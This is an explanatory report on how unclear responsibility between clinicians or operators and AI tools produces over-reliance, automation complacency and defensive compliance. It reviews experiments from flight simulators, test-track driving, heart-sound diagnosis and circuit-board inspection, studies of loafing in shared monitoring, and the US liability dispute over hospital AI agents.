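# How unclear responsibility between people and AI leads to defensive compliance or over-reliance

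## What a responsibility boundary is and how it becomes unclear

When a person and an AI system both contribute to a decision, the responsibility boundary separates what the person must judge, check and answer for from what falls to the AI or its maker. Often nobody has set this boundary, and the person's judgement can then go wrong. They may stop checking the AI's output, or they may check it well but then choose whatever is safest for themselves.

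In a hypothetical case, a radiologist reads brain scans for an emergency department, and an AI tool checks the same scans and flags suspected bleeds. The hospital bought the tool from a developer, connected it to its own scanners and added one sentence about it to its policy, stating that the doctor "remains responsible". One night the tool doesn't flag a scan that contains a small bleed. The radiologist signs the scan off as normal, and the patient collapses at home. Responsibility for the missed bleed could lie with the radiologist, the hospital, the developer or some combination of them.

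### Five meanings of "responsible"

The question of who is responsible has several correct answers because "responsible" has several meanings. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) takes four of them from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart: causal responsibility, role responsibility, legal liability and moral responsibility. To help explain how people behave, this report replaces moral responsibility with accountability, which is narrower and more practical, and adds a fifth, psychological item, felt responsibility.

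Assigned tasks are the duties that come with a role. Reading the scan is plainly the radiologist's task. Making sure that the tool still works after the hospital replaces a scanner is also a task, but the one-sentence policy doesn't assign it to anyone in particular.

Causal contribution is different and extends to more parties. Porter and colleagues suggest counting something as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the outcome. The radiologist's signature passes this test, and perhaps the hospital's decision to leave one doctor with the whole night's list does too. The missing flag passes only if a flag would have made the radiologist look again, so whether the software helped cause the harm depends partly on how the radiologist was using it.

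Felt responsibility is how strongly a person feels that an outcome is theirs to bring about or answer for. It can be low even where their formal duty is heaviest. A radiologist who has watched an AI tool catch bleeds for a year may come to feel that finding them is partly the tool's job, even if policy assigns that duty to the radiologist.

Accountability is the expectation of having to justify one's conduct to someone who can reward or punish it. The software engineer Ian Sommerville points out in *Models for Responsibility Assignment* that any statement of the form "X is responsible for Y" implies an authority who can decide whether X did the job, and that this authority needs evidence such as logs. In the hospital, the evidence is a signed report and a record of what the tool flagged. Both lead the head of department to question the radiologist, while the developer answers to the hospital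 only through a contract.

Liability is the legal responsibility to pay for harm or be sanctioned for it. Porter and colleagues treat causation and a legal duty as necessary but not sufficient for liability, and they hold that an AI system cannot be liable because it is not a legal person. Contracts can assign liability very differently from responsibility in the other four senses. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities, in which the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

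"The doctor remains responsible" covers only part of this list. It establishes who will have to explain a missed bleed, and perhaps who will pay for it, but not which checks the radiologist should make, how thorough they should be, or what to assume about the tool. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) calls this sort of gap in clinical AI an "accountability vacuum". The gap can exist even where there is relevant law, because the work has not been clearly allocated or nobody is carrying it out.

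### Four ways the line gets lost

Sommerville lists six "responsibility vulnerabilities", which are states of a system in which a duty may go undone and cause the whole system to fail. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) adapted this kind of analysis to safety-critical AI. Four situations matter most for a person working beside an AI tool, and they do not correspond exactly to Sommerville's six.

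Sometimes nobody is assigned to do the check. Sommerville traces this to designers who plan for normal operation and give no thought to exceptions. In medicine, the problem most likely to be left unassigned is gradual decline. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* describes how a clinical AI system's performance can erode as data, patients and working habits change, while the usual reporting systems are triggered only by distinct incidents. Suppose the hospital's new scanner produces slightly different images and the tool begins to miss more small bleeds each month. The radiologist sees one scan at a time, the IT department confirms that the software is running, and the developer never sees the hospital's scans. Each miss looks like bad luck because nobody is responsible for tracking misses over time.

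A check can also disappear because two parties each assume that the other performs it. The developer built the tool as a second look, assuming that the radiologist reads every scan in full. The radiologist, with forty scans waiting, assumes that the tool has already screened for bleeds and spends the time on everything else. Both assumptions are understandable. The closest entry in Sommerville's list is the uncommunicated duty, which is formally assigned to someone who is never told about it. What he calls duplicated responsibility is the reverse problem, since there both parties do the work. In a close parallel, some endoscopy tools confirm that the doctor has viewed every landmark of the upper gut, which signals that the doctor can stop looking. If the tool indicates a complete examination and disease later comes to light, *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal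 Endoscopy* expects responsibility to stay with the doctor.

A duty can also be assigned to someone who cannot perform it. Sommerville distinguishes between lack of competence or resources, too many duties at once, and responsibility without authority over the people whose help it requires. Porter and colleagues test for the same problem by asking whether a role is clear, appropriate to its context, practically achievable and free of conflict with the holder's other duties. Expecting a driver to take over instantly from an autonomous vehicle fails the requirement that a role be achievable, as would expecting the radiologist to reread every scan from scratch in the minute the schedule allows. The person responsible may also lack information. Bettelheim reports the concern that an AI system may make a plausible treatment recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis,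 without the physician being able to verify the inputs. Such boundaries are clear on paper, but they mislead because everyone else relies on a safeguard that does not work. The clinician then becomes what Porter and colleagues call a "liability sink", the person who absorbs the legal liability for a system's errors.

Last, the parties may leave blame unsettled until somebody gets hurt. Sommerville observes that where duties cross from one organisation to another, the contract is often vague or merely implicit, and people turn to the law to resolve the ambiguity only after a failure. The review *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a hospital study in which radiologists had the duty to diagnose pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, yet responsibility for 12 missed cases remained unclear. This uncertainty affects people differently from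 the other kinds because a radiologist may know exactly what to check and still not know what will happen to them if they get it wrong.

### The dispute over AI agents in US hospitals

In 2026, US health systems began to consider AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) reports that health systems and the leading AI developers disagree over who will control the agents and who will be responsible for them. "There's a standoff right now", Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, told a conference in New York. Hospitals fear that an agent might act outside their protected systems and expose patients' records, and that clinicians will not know why an agent did what it did.

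Anderson said that in most states the health care provider is currently liable, whether or not AI was used. But Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim a few weeks later that US courts are coming to treat an AI system's actions as the responsibility of the companies that design, train and deploy it. Both statements can be true, because a hospital also deploys the systems it buys, but a doctor who read both would struggle to say who is liable. Anderson said that Utah was considering shared liability. She also pointed to Doctronic, a company testing AI-assisted prescription renewals there, which has taken out malpractice insurance.

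According to Bettelheim, hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how AI systems perform, because hospitals find it hard to spot flaws in an opaque product. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, accepts some monitoring but wants the federal regulator to avoid rules that add burdens regardless of a product's actual risk. Everyone in the sector accepts that someone should check for slow decline in performance, but no one has agreed who. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association has proposed a division of duties among physicians, developers and health organisations, but a proposal from one party does not settle the matter.

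### Over-reliance and defensive compliance

Over-reliance means accepting wrong AI output when one could have found the error. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that it is a behaviour, not a feeling. Trust often leads to it, but a radiologist who somewhat distrusts a tool can still over-rely on it to save time.

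Automation complacency is checking an automated aid less than its error rate warrants, usually because it has worked well so far. A radiologist using a tool that flags bleeds on scans can be complacent all night without harm if the tool makes no mistakes, because over-reliance occurs only when there is an error to accept. Automation bias is using an automated cue in place of one's own search for evidence, and so repeating the aid's errors. It produces omission errors, such as missing a bleed because the tool didn't flag it, and commission errors, such as treating a harmless calcification as a bleed because the tool flagged it.

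Unlike those terms, a defensive decision involves fear. *C. Y. A.* (Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer, 2018) defines it as one in which a manager ranks one option as best for the organisation but deliberately chooses another that gives more protection against personal consequences. The 950 public administration managers in the study classed, on average, 2.5 of their ten most important decisions of the past year as defensive. No AI was involved, so the habit predates the technology. More broadly, a defensive decision is any choice that a person thinks is worse for the patient, client or public but easier to defend.

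Defensive compliance means following an AI's advice, or a set procedure, mainly to avoid blame. Suppose an AI tool flags a bleed, but the radiologist looks carefully and is confident that there is none. The log would permanently record an override, meaning a decision against the AI's recommendation, so the radiologist reports a possible bleed and orders another scan. Checklist compliance means completing and recording prescribed steps without exercising the judgement that the steps were meant to prompt.

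Doctors do fear legal liability. For *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, Stroud, Curtis and colleagues (2025) interviewed 42 US physicians about hypothetical psychiatric tools, and the physicians raised liability as one of the risks. Interviews of this kind cannot show whether the fear changes what doctors do. It is also not obvious which way the fear would push them, since that depends on what others blame them for. Researchers have begun to measure this blame with mock juries.

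### From control rooms to AI agents

Early forms of both defensive compliance and over-reliance appear in *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about industrial control rooms. Bainbridge argued that designers who try to eliminate the unreliable human operator still leave that operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, chiefly monitoring. Even a highly motivated person, Bainbridge noted, cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens, and operators will not monitor a machine well if it has worked acceptably for a long time. Operators also cannot check the computer's decisions in real time, because engineers install it to decide faster and on more factors than a person can. They can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, and if human judgement was not good enough to make the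 decisions, it is hard to see why it would be good enough to approve them. Managers traditionally responded by making operators keep a log, but Bainbridge remarked that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are", which is effectively checklist compliance.

Operators could also rely on automation too little. Bainbridge knew of one plant where they switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley introduced what are now the standard terms, misuse for relying on automation too much and disuse for relying on it too little. Language models made it harder to judge how much to rely on a system because, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, a model's answer can be partly right and its fluent prose is easily mistaken for competence. With agents, the person may no longer see each decision before it takes effect, which makes the old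 question of who monitors the machine harder to answer.

The claim that unclear responsibility causes both over-reliance and defensive compliance still needs testing. People who believe they share a check may each put less effort into it, which psychologists call social loafing, and people who cannot predict blame may protect themselves even when this makes someone else worse off. But both patterns may also occur when responsibility is clear. Bainbridge's operators had a plain duty to monitor, and she expected them to fail at it anyway. A radiologist who orders a needless scan may know exactly who would answer for a missed bleed. Good evidence for the claim would have to show people checking more, or choosing less defensively, once somebody tells them which errors are theirs to catch and how others will judge them, with the workload and the AI's accuracy held constant.

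## How people stop checking an automated aid

The best-documented reason people stop checking an automated aid is that their attention is limited. Most jobs make several demands on it at once, and people can save some by checking less often on an aid that has worked well so far. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have built much of their account of automation complacency on this idea, which doesn't depend on any confusion about duties.

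In the first weeks with an AI tool, a radiologist with forty scans to read will read each one in full and then look at what the tool flagged. The two nearly always agree, so fully reading an unflagged scan almost never turns up anything new. The radiologist also has phone calls to answer, a surgeon waiting for an opinion and a report to finish. Neglecting those jobs causes visible problems, while neglecting unflagged scans doesn't, so the radiologist spends less time on the scans, probably without deciding to. When the tool then misses a small bleed, the scan appears on the screen just as a correctly passed scan would, and nothing prompts the radiologist to look more closely. They may not hear about the patient for days, if at all, and until then they count the miss as another success for the tool.

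### Steady and varying reliability in a flight simulator

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that this sort of complacency makes people miss failures. Forty participants flew a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They kept a target centred and managed the aircraft's fuel by hand, while an automated routine monitored the gauges and corrected malfunctions. The routine sometimes missed a malfunction, which the participant then had to spot.

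*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had already described what appears to be the first of the two experiments, with 24 people. In every ten-minute block there were 16 malfunctions, in each of which a gauge pointer shifted off centre. When the routine caught a malfunction, a red light came on and the pointer returned to normal after four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to press the right key before the fault cleared itself. In one group, reliability stayed constant, with the routine catching 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block for half the participants and 9 for the other half. In the second group, reliability alternated between those two levels every ten minutes.

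The researchers expected constant reliability to harm people's monitoring more than varying reliability. They drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of a "premature cognitive commitment", an assumption that a person forms on first encountering a device and that strengthens each time the device behaves the same way. The two groups started roughly level, but from the second block onwards, as predicted, the group with varying reliability detected significantly more of the malfunctions that the routine had missed. Their detection rate climbed above 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's rate stayed low. When the researchers shut the routine off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but never caught up.

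Within the constant group, people whose routine caught 9 of the 16 malfunctions in each block were no better at detecting the ones it missed than people whose routine caught 14, even though they had seven misses to find instead of two. This surprised the researchers. Constant reliability reduced detection in this experiment, and the level of reliability made no measurable difference, so even a mediocre aid can make people less watchful if its performance is steady. Outside the laboratory, high reliability probably adds to the problem, because an aid that seldom fails gives its user few reasons to doubt it and little practice at catching its errors.

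In the second experiment in the 1993 paper, people had nothing to do except watch the gauges. They detected failures very efficiently, and it no longer mattered whether reliability was constant or varied. Evidently, people had missed failures in these half-hour sessions mainly because they had other tasks to do, rather than because of the boredom that had worried Bainbridge.

Simple learning may be enough to produce this pattern. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) presents a computer model made of simple connected units that learn from experience. The model accounts for the basic complacency effect, the effect of varying reliability, and what happens when the automation hands control back to the operator from time to time. Nothing in the model represents whose job the monitoring is, so the simulator results can be explained without assuming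 confusion over responsibility. The model's success doesn't prove that people learn in the same way.

### A single model of complacency and automation bias

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed two decades of such experiments and concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap, with attention central to both. Its model starts with complacency potential, a person's readiness to rely on an aid without checking it. This readiness depends on features of the aid, such as its reliability and consistency, and of the person, such as their attitude to technology and confidence in their own ability. Whether the person acts on it depends on the situation. For example, a radiologist may check every scan when rested and reading only five, but leave some unchecked at four in the morning with forty to read.

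Once a person's readiness to rely on an aid affects their behaviour, they may look at less of the underlying information, or look at it without properly taking it in. While the aid is right, each uneventful hour makes them a little readier to rely on it. When the aid is wrong, they make an omission error or a commission error, and become more careful if they find out. With a good aid, experiences that discourage reliance are therefore much rarer than those that encourage it, especially in work like radiology, where the person who made the error may never learn of it.

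Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. They concluded that simple practice did not overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, which also affected teams. In a later experiment, described in the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, along with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the following 40 were wrong. Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers lost almost half of their accuracy when the suggestion was wrong. They rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong, compared with 79.7% and 19.8% for the least experienced. These figures show how susceptible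 readers are to wrong suggestions, but they don't measure how often readers go wrong at work, because the suggestions were wrong far more often than a hospital would be likely to tolerate.

### How much checking is enough

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that a missed failure does not by itself show that anyone was complacent. A person with several displays to watch can only look at each one occasionally, and even someone who follows the best possible schedule will miss things that happen between looks. In the flight simulator, a malfunction lasted ten seconds, so a participant who glanced at the gauges once every 20 seconds would miss about half of them. Whether that is too few glances depends on how much the tracking and fuel tasks matter and how serious a missed malfunction is. Moray and Inagaki wanted researchers to work out the optimal rate of checking first, and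 to call people complacent only if they checked less often than that.

The same reasoning can excuse the radiologist. Suppose that a full reading takes five minutes and that the tool misses a bleed on one scan in every 500. The radiologist would then spend about 42 hours on full readings for each bleed the tool missed. If the radiologist could find more disease by spending those hours on something else, skimming the unflagged scans is defensible, even when it leads to a missed bleed.

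In 2004, Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel called complacency a folk model, meaning an everyday label that passes for an explanation. An investigator finds that a pilot missed a warning and concludes that the pilot was complacent. The missed warning is the only evidence of complacency, so no finding could have counted against the diagnosis.

In the simulator experiments, both groups had the same competing tasks, and Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant differences in how well they did the tracking and fuel management. The group whose automation varied in reliability caught many more failures without doing measurably worse on these other tasks, which suggests that the constant-reliability group's neglect of the gauges was not a better use of attention.

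*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* responds to Moray and Inagaki's challenge by calculating the optimal way to divide attention in a flight simulation of this kind, with a cost assigned to each way of dividing it. The optimum was the same however reliable the automation was. Participants in an earlier experiment who had constant, highly reliable automation monitored it in a way that had a higher cost than the optimum. The result depends on the costs the modellers chose. In the radiologist calculation, the right amount of checking does change with the tool's error rate.

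Experiments that log what people look up provide a more convincing reply, and Parasuraman and Manzey rely heavily on them. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had participants run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers knew which readings a person needed to verify each diagnosis, so they could count how many of those readings each participant opened. Participants generally opened too few, even while the aid was still giving correct diagnoses, and those who later followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked especially little. Participants who had seen the aid fail during training checked more, but still not everything they needed to. This suggests that the pessimistic conclusion about training applies mainly to telling people about errors and less to letting them experience some.

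Such a log addresses Dekker and Hollnagel's complaint, because it can show whether someone checked well or poorly, whatever the outcome. Moray and Inagaki's complaint still applies in most workplaces. In a simulated life-support system, there is a definite list of the readings needed to answer each question, but no such list exists for a night of emergency radiology. People who call a doctor complacent after an accident have rarely worked out how much checking the doctor should have done.

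### Drivers who watched the road and still crashed

Even a perfect record of where people look would not show how ready they are to act on what they see. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) put 106 Volvo employees, one at a time, in a car on a test track. The car steered itself and followed a lead vehicle at up to 70 km/h for half an hour, with very few faults. Then the lead vehicle swerved and revealed an obstacle about three seconds ahead, either an inflatable car or a full garbage bag. The obstacle had also been briefly visible from a bend, 14 seconds before the car reached it.

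The first 30 drivers received only a general instruction to supervise the car, and no reminders. More than a third of them looked away from the road for over eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The car braked by itself in this experiment, so the researchers could not tell which drivers would otherwise have crashed.

They then removed the automatic braking and tried to reduce the inattention. Sixteen drivers read in a manual that they were responsible for the vehicle's safety even while the automation was on, and a warning appeared if they looked away for too long. None looked away for as long as eight seconds. Another 60 drivers received half an hour of training, which explained that the car would not detect objects on the road. Most took it in a class some days before the drive, and half of the 60 also got reminders to keep their hands on the wheel.

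Of these 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the obstacle. All five who crashed after reading the manual were looking at the road ahead throughout the last five seconds. Of the trained drivers who crashed, 38% glanced away at some point in the final seconds. Seven of the nine who crashed despite reminders to hold the wheel were holding it.

The interviews suggested that the drivers' expectations helped explain the crashes. Most of the trained drivers who crashed said they had realised too late that they needed to act. Those who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who did not, but they gave these ratings afterwards and may have been explaining their behaviour to themselves. One driver had been about to steer around the garbage bag but thought the car would do it. This driver said they "did not know that I should act on my own", although the manual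 they had read before setting off gave them that duty.

Victor and colleagues compare the situation to a ball that falls between two players because of a mix-up over who will catch it. The drivers were looking and could have acted, but many did not treat avoiding the obstacle as their job until it was too late. This looks very much like a failure to feel responsible, though the researchers explain it as a wrong prediction about the car, and they measured trust and expectations, not responsibility. The two explanations are difficult to separate in practice, since a driver who is sure that the car will brake has no reason to feel that braking is up to them.

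The crash rate would probably be different on a real road. Two test leaders sat in the car, there was no other traffic, and some drivers said that hitting the object would probably not have been dangerous. A newer simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026), found a milder version of the same gap between seeing and acting. In Level 2 driving, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. This automation had no consistent effect on how soon drivers first looked at a hazard, but they began to respond later than when driving manually, leaving less time before a collision.

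### Doctors who judged for themselves and then gave way

An obvious remedy is to have people make their own judgement before they see the machine's. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, using an AI tool that got steadily worse. They asked 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's recommendation first. The other half listened and gave an answer before seeing the recommendation, and could then revise their answer.

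The researchers told everyone that the tool had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had set its recommendations by hand. It was right in nine of the first ten cases, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. In those last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was badly wrong.

The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. At the start, they did worse than the tool would have alone. In the later blocks they did better than the tool, so they were catching some of its errors. But they did worse than the judge-first doctors had in their unaided answers. Six participants (12.5%) reported without prompting that the tool had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the tool had changed, the figure rose to 37.5%.

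Judging first did not help. The two groups were about equally accurate across the whole experiment, and in the last block the judge-first group got 52% right, against 65% for those who had seen the AI's answer first. With only 24 people in each group, that gap could easily shrink or vanish in a repeat. The lack of any benefit is more striking, because the judge-first doctors' initial answers did not get significantly worse over the four blocks. Every AI recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so a score of 52% means that these doctors' final answers matched the AI's wrong ones in nearly half of the cases. Some of those errors were already in the doctors' initial answers, and the rest came from doctors who changed a right answer to match the AI's.

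Inattention cannot easily explain this. These doctors had listened to the sound and committed to an answer, so they had not skipped the check, and giving up a correct answer is a stronger form of automation bias than never looking for one. Schlicker and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. The doctors' confidence in their own first answers fell sooner than their trust in the tool, even though their unaided accuracy held steady. Having heard that the tool was 96% accurate, they may have taken each disagreement as evidence that they were wrong. If so, the stated accuracy produced much of the trust that a long record of success produces in the simulator experiments, since the doctors saw only ten cases in which the tool performed well.

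Other evidence is more favourable to having people judge first. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's department of biomedical informatics, describes research in which people deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming a view. Physicians did too, particularly when they saw a language model's explanation first. The heart-sound tool gave only a one-word verdict, which may shape a first impression less than a persuasive explanation does. Judging first might therefore protect people from being swayed by an argument without giving them the confidence to disagree with a machine they believe is better than they are.

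The heart-sound experiment also has limits. The tool deteriorated faster and more completely than most real systems would, always in the same order, and the doctors had no patient to examine and no medical history to consult. Because of the mismatched pictures, we can't tell how much of the result in the last block was due to the wrong recommendations alone. But a slow decline on a busy ward would probably be harder to notice than a collapse within 40 cases. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed to detect a slow decline, because they can follow a tool's results across many patients.

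### Poor checking under a clear duty

In all of these experiments, one person was clearly responsible for the task. Parasuraman and colleagues told their participants, who had no second operator to rely on, that the automated routine was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it and deal with any malfunction it missed. The test-track drivers had their responsibility stated in writing, and the doctors gave the final classification themselves. Over-reliance can evidently occur even when responsibility is clear, so a hospital should not expect to stop the missed bleeds by replacing "the doctor remains responsible" with clearer wording.

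However, the duties in these experiments were less clear than that suggests. The simulator participants were also told to focus on tracking and fuel management because the monitoring would be automated, so the same instructions gave them a duty to supervise and a reason to neglect it. The doctors' job was to classify heart sounds, and the paper describes no separate instruction to watch the tool for signs of decline. Schlicker and colleagues recommend further research in which people train for clearly specified oversight roles.

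The test-track study comes closest to showing whether a clearer duty would help. About 31% of the drivers who had only read the manual crashed, compared with 27% of those whose training had spelled out which obstacles the car would not detect, and there was no significant difference between any of the conditions. But the groups were small and some drivers had taken the class up to two weeks before the test, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. It also varied how fully drivers understood their duty, not whether they had one. None of these experiments changed who was responsible while keeping the task and the aid the same, so they cannot show how much unclear responsibility reduces checking beyond people's ordinary tendency to save attention, or how much of the lost effort comes from treating the machine as a colleague who is already doing part of the work.

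## How sharing a task with an AI lowers effort

A person may also check less because they regard the AI as a partner covering the same task, like the radiologist who assumes the tool has already screened for bleeds. This could happen even when the person has attention to spare, such as on a quiet night with only five scans to read. If it does, unclear responsibility could directly cause over-reliance, because the radiologist would be relying on the tool for a check that nobody had assigned to it.

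### Loafing, diffusion of responsibility and sense of agency

Social loafing is the behaviour of putting less effort into a task when others share it. In the classic experiments, people clapped more quietly and pulled less hard on a rope when others joined in than when alone. Diffusion of responsibility is the feeling that an outcome is less one's own because others share it, and it can cause loafing. *Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations* cites an experiment with 32 brainstorming teams in which diffusion of responsibility helped explain why people in larger and more scattered teams loafed more.

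People also loaf for other reasons. The psychologists Karau and Williams argued in 1993 that people work hard on a shared task only as far as they expect their effort to help produce a result they value. Someone who feels fully responsible may still ease off if a partner seems able to do the job alone.

A sense of agency is the feeling of controlling one's actions and their outcomes. It can weaken even when nobody else shares the responsibility. If software offers a doctor a single button marked "accept", the doctor may press it and feel that the outcome was not really their doing.

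Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues, in *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, use "algorithmic loafing" to mean mindlessly following a machine's recommendations because one is reluctant to think about them. The term compares this behavior to loafing in human teams, and the comparison may not hold. Karau and Williams found that people loaf more when a co-worker performs well and when team members duplicate each other's work. A good AI tool that reads the same scans as a radiologist meets both conditions. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) adds that handing work to an AI has fewer social consequences because there is no relationship to protect. But people loaf less when others can identify their contribution, which may apply to radiologists because they sign every report.

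### When checking pays

A simple rule helps to relate these ideas. It is this report's own illustration, not a published model. Checking is worth a person's while when

e × d × s × L > k

Here e is the AI's error rate, d is the chance a check finds an error, s is the share of the loss the person feels is theirs, L is the size of the loss, and k is the effort of checking, in the same units as L.

Suppose the AI is wrong in 2% of cases (e = 0.02), a check finds 70% of its errors (d = 0.7), an uncaught error causes a loss of 1,000, and the effort of checking is equivalent to a loss of 5. A check is worth 0.02 × 0.7 × 1 × 1,000 = 14 to someone who feels the whole loss as their own (s = 1), so they check. It is worth only 4.2 to someone who feels that 30% of the loss is theirs (s = 0.3), so they skip it. In this example, people stop checking when the share they feel falls below about 36%. The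 check is still worth 14 to the patient, who bears the whole loss either way.

Complacency from limited attention works through other terms, namely how often the radiologist believes the tool is wrong and the cost of checking. After a long run of successes, a radiologist who feels fully responsible may come to believe that the tool is wrong only 0.5% of the time. The radiologist then values a check at 3.5 and skips it. A surgeon waiting on the phone raises the cost of checking. If it reaches 15, even a radiologist who feels fully responsible and has an accurate view of the tool will not check.

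Having a human colleague as a back-up can have the same effect as feeling less responsible. Suppose the radiologist feels the whole loss but expects a colleague to catch 70% of the tool's errors later. An error would then get past the colleague in 0.6% of cases, and the radiologist's check is again worth 4.2. Someone who only saw the radiologist stop checking could not tell whether the radiologist felt less responsible or thought the check was less necessary. To separate the two, researchers have to ask people how responsible they feel, or change that feeling while keeping the back-up the same.

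### Inspecting circuit boards after a robot

The rule assumes that a person either checks or doesn't, but people can also check without paying much attention. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) may have observed this in *Lean back or lean in?*. They had 42 students search 320 images of circuit boards for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults. The images were blurred, and students moved a small window over them with the mouse to sharpen one part at a time, so the software could record how much of each board they uncovered and how long they took.

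About half of the students worked alone. The rest received boards that a robot arm had supposedly inspected first, with red marks around the defects. They had to find any defects the robot had missed. In the first three blocks of 80 images, the robot marked every defect. In the last block, it missed five of the 24 defects.

Students working alone found an average of 4.23 of those five defects, while those working after the robot found 3.30. Yet both groups uncovered around 90% of the boards, and in both the time spent per image fell from about 19 seconds to about 11. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students working after the robot kept up the routine of searching but gave less attention to what they uncovered. In terms of the checking rule, they still made the effort to check but were less likely to find the error. This is an inference, because mouse movements show what was visible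 to the students, not how attentively they looked at it.

The researchers asked students how much they agreed with the statement "I felt responsible for the task". Both groups agreed, with no significant difference. If the students paired with the robot were loafing, they either did not feel less responsible or did not report it.

The robot's partners may not have been loafing. The groups were small, and the difference in detection would narrowly miss the usual threshold for significance in a two-sided test. The robot's partners also had far less practice. Students working alone had 72 unmarked defects to find before the last block, while the robot's partners had met none since training. People often miss things they rarely find, a well-known problem in mammography and baggage screening, and this alone could explain the gap.

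An experiment with a human partner had a similar result. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, had people search simulated mammograms for a hidden letter E. Some of them saw marks from a supposed colleague who had found every target until the last block and then found none. In that block they found 3.05 of the nine targets on average, which was not significantly different from the 3.21 found by people working alone. They also did not spend significantly less time searching. In a companion experiment, where inspectors could not see each other's marks, Cymek found no loafing by either the first or the second inspector. In both experiments, two inspectors together found far more targets than one.

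An earlier experiment with a robot also found no loafing in people's behavior. Onnasch and Panayotidis (2020) had people fill gift bags with cotton balls, first alone and then alongside either a person or a robot. Their output did not differ, though those paired with the robot tended to report making the least effort.

### Sharing the monitoring with another person

The evidence for loafing is stronger when two people share the job of monitoring an automated system. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, had 36 participants run a simulated chemical plant. They ordered chemicals, changed coolant, and watched an automated system that diagnosed the state of the reaction chambers. They had to open two readings to verify a diagnosis. Some worked as the only operator. Others learned that a crewmate was monitoring the same system, that both were responsible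 for it, and that only the team's performance would count.

Over 144 diagnoses, people working alone made about 112 full checks on average, and people with a crewmate made about 85. The gap widened over the 48 minutes, as people working alone began to check slightly more and people with a crewmate slightly less. Together, the two members of a pair covered 125 diagnoses, not significantly more than one person working alone.

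Unlike the complacency experiments, this one changed who was responsible while keeping the tasks and the automation the same. The participants noticed the change. When asked on a four-point scale whether they had been solely responsible for the monitoring, people working alone typically answered 4 and people with a crewmate 1.5. People with a crewmate checked less, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how liable or motivated they said they felt. Perhaps those who shared responsibility thought one careful person was enough, or perhaps a four-point scale was too coarse to pick up the difference among 36 people.

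*Human Redundancy in Automation Monitoring* (Domeinski, Wagner and colleagues, 2007) had already reported this kind of loafing. People who believed that a crewmate was also monitoring the automation checked it less and were more likely to miss its failures. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013) found the same with 46 participants. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people sharing the task found 25% fewer failures than people working alone.

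The two later experiments included another group that also had a crewmate but expected feedback on their own monitoring. In this group, the loafing shrank in the 2013 experiment and disappeared in the 2018 one. These participants had the same back-up as the others, so the belief that a crewmate would catch the errors cannot fully explain why people who shared the task checked less. It also mattered whether anyone would see each person's work. Neither result shows how responsible people felt, since expecting feedback may just make a poor performance more embarrassing.

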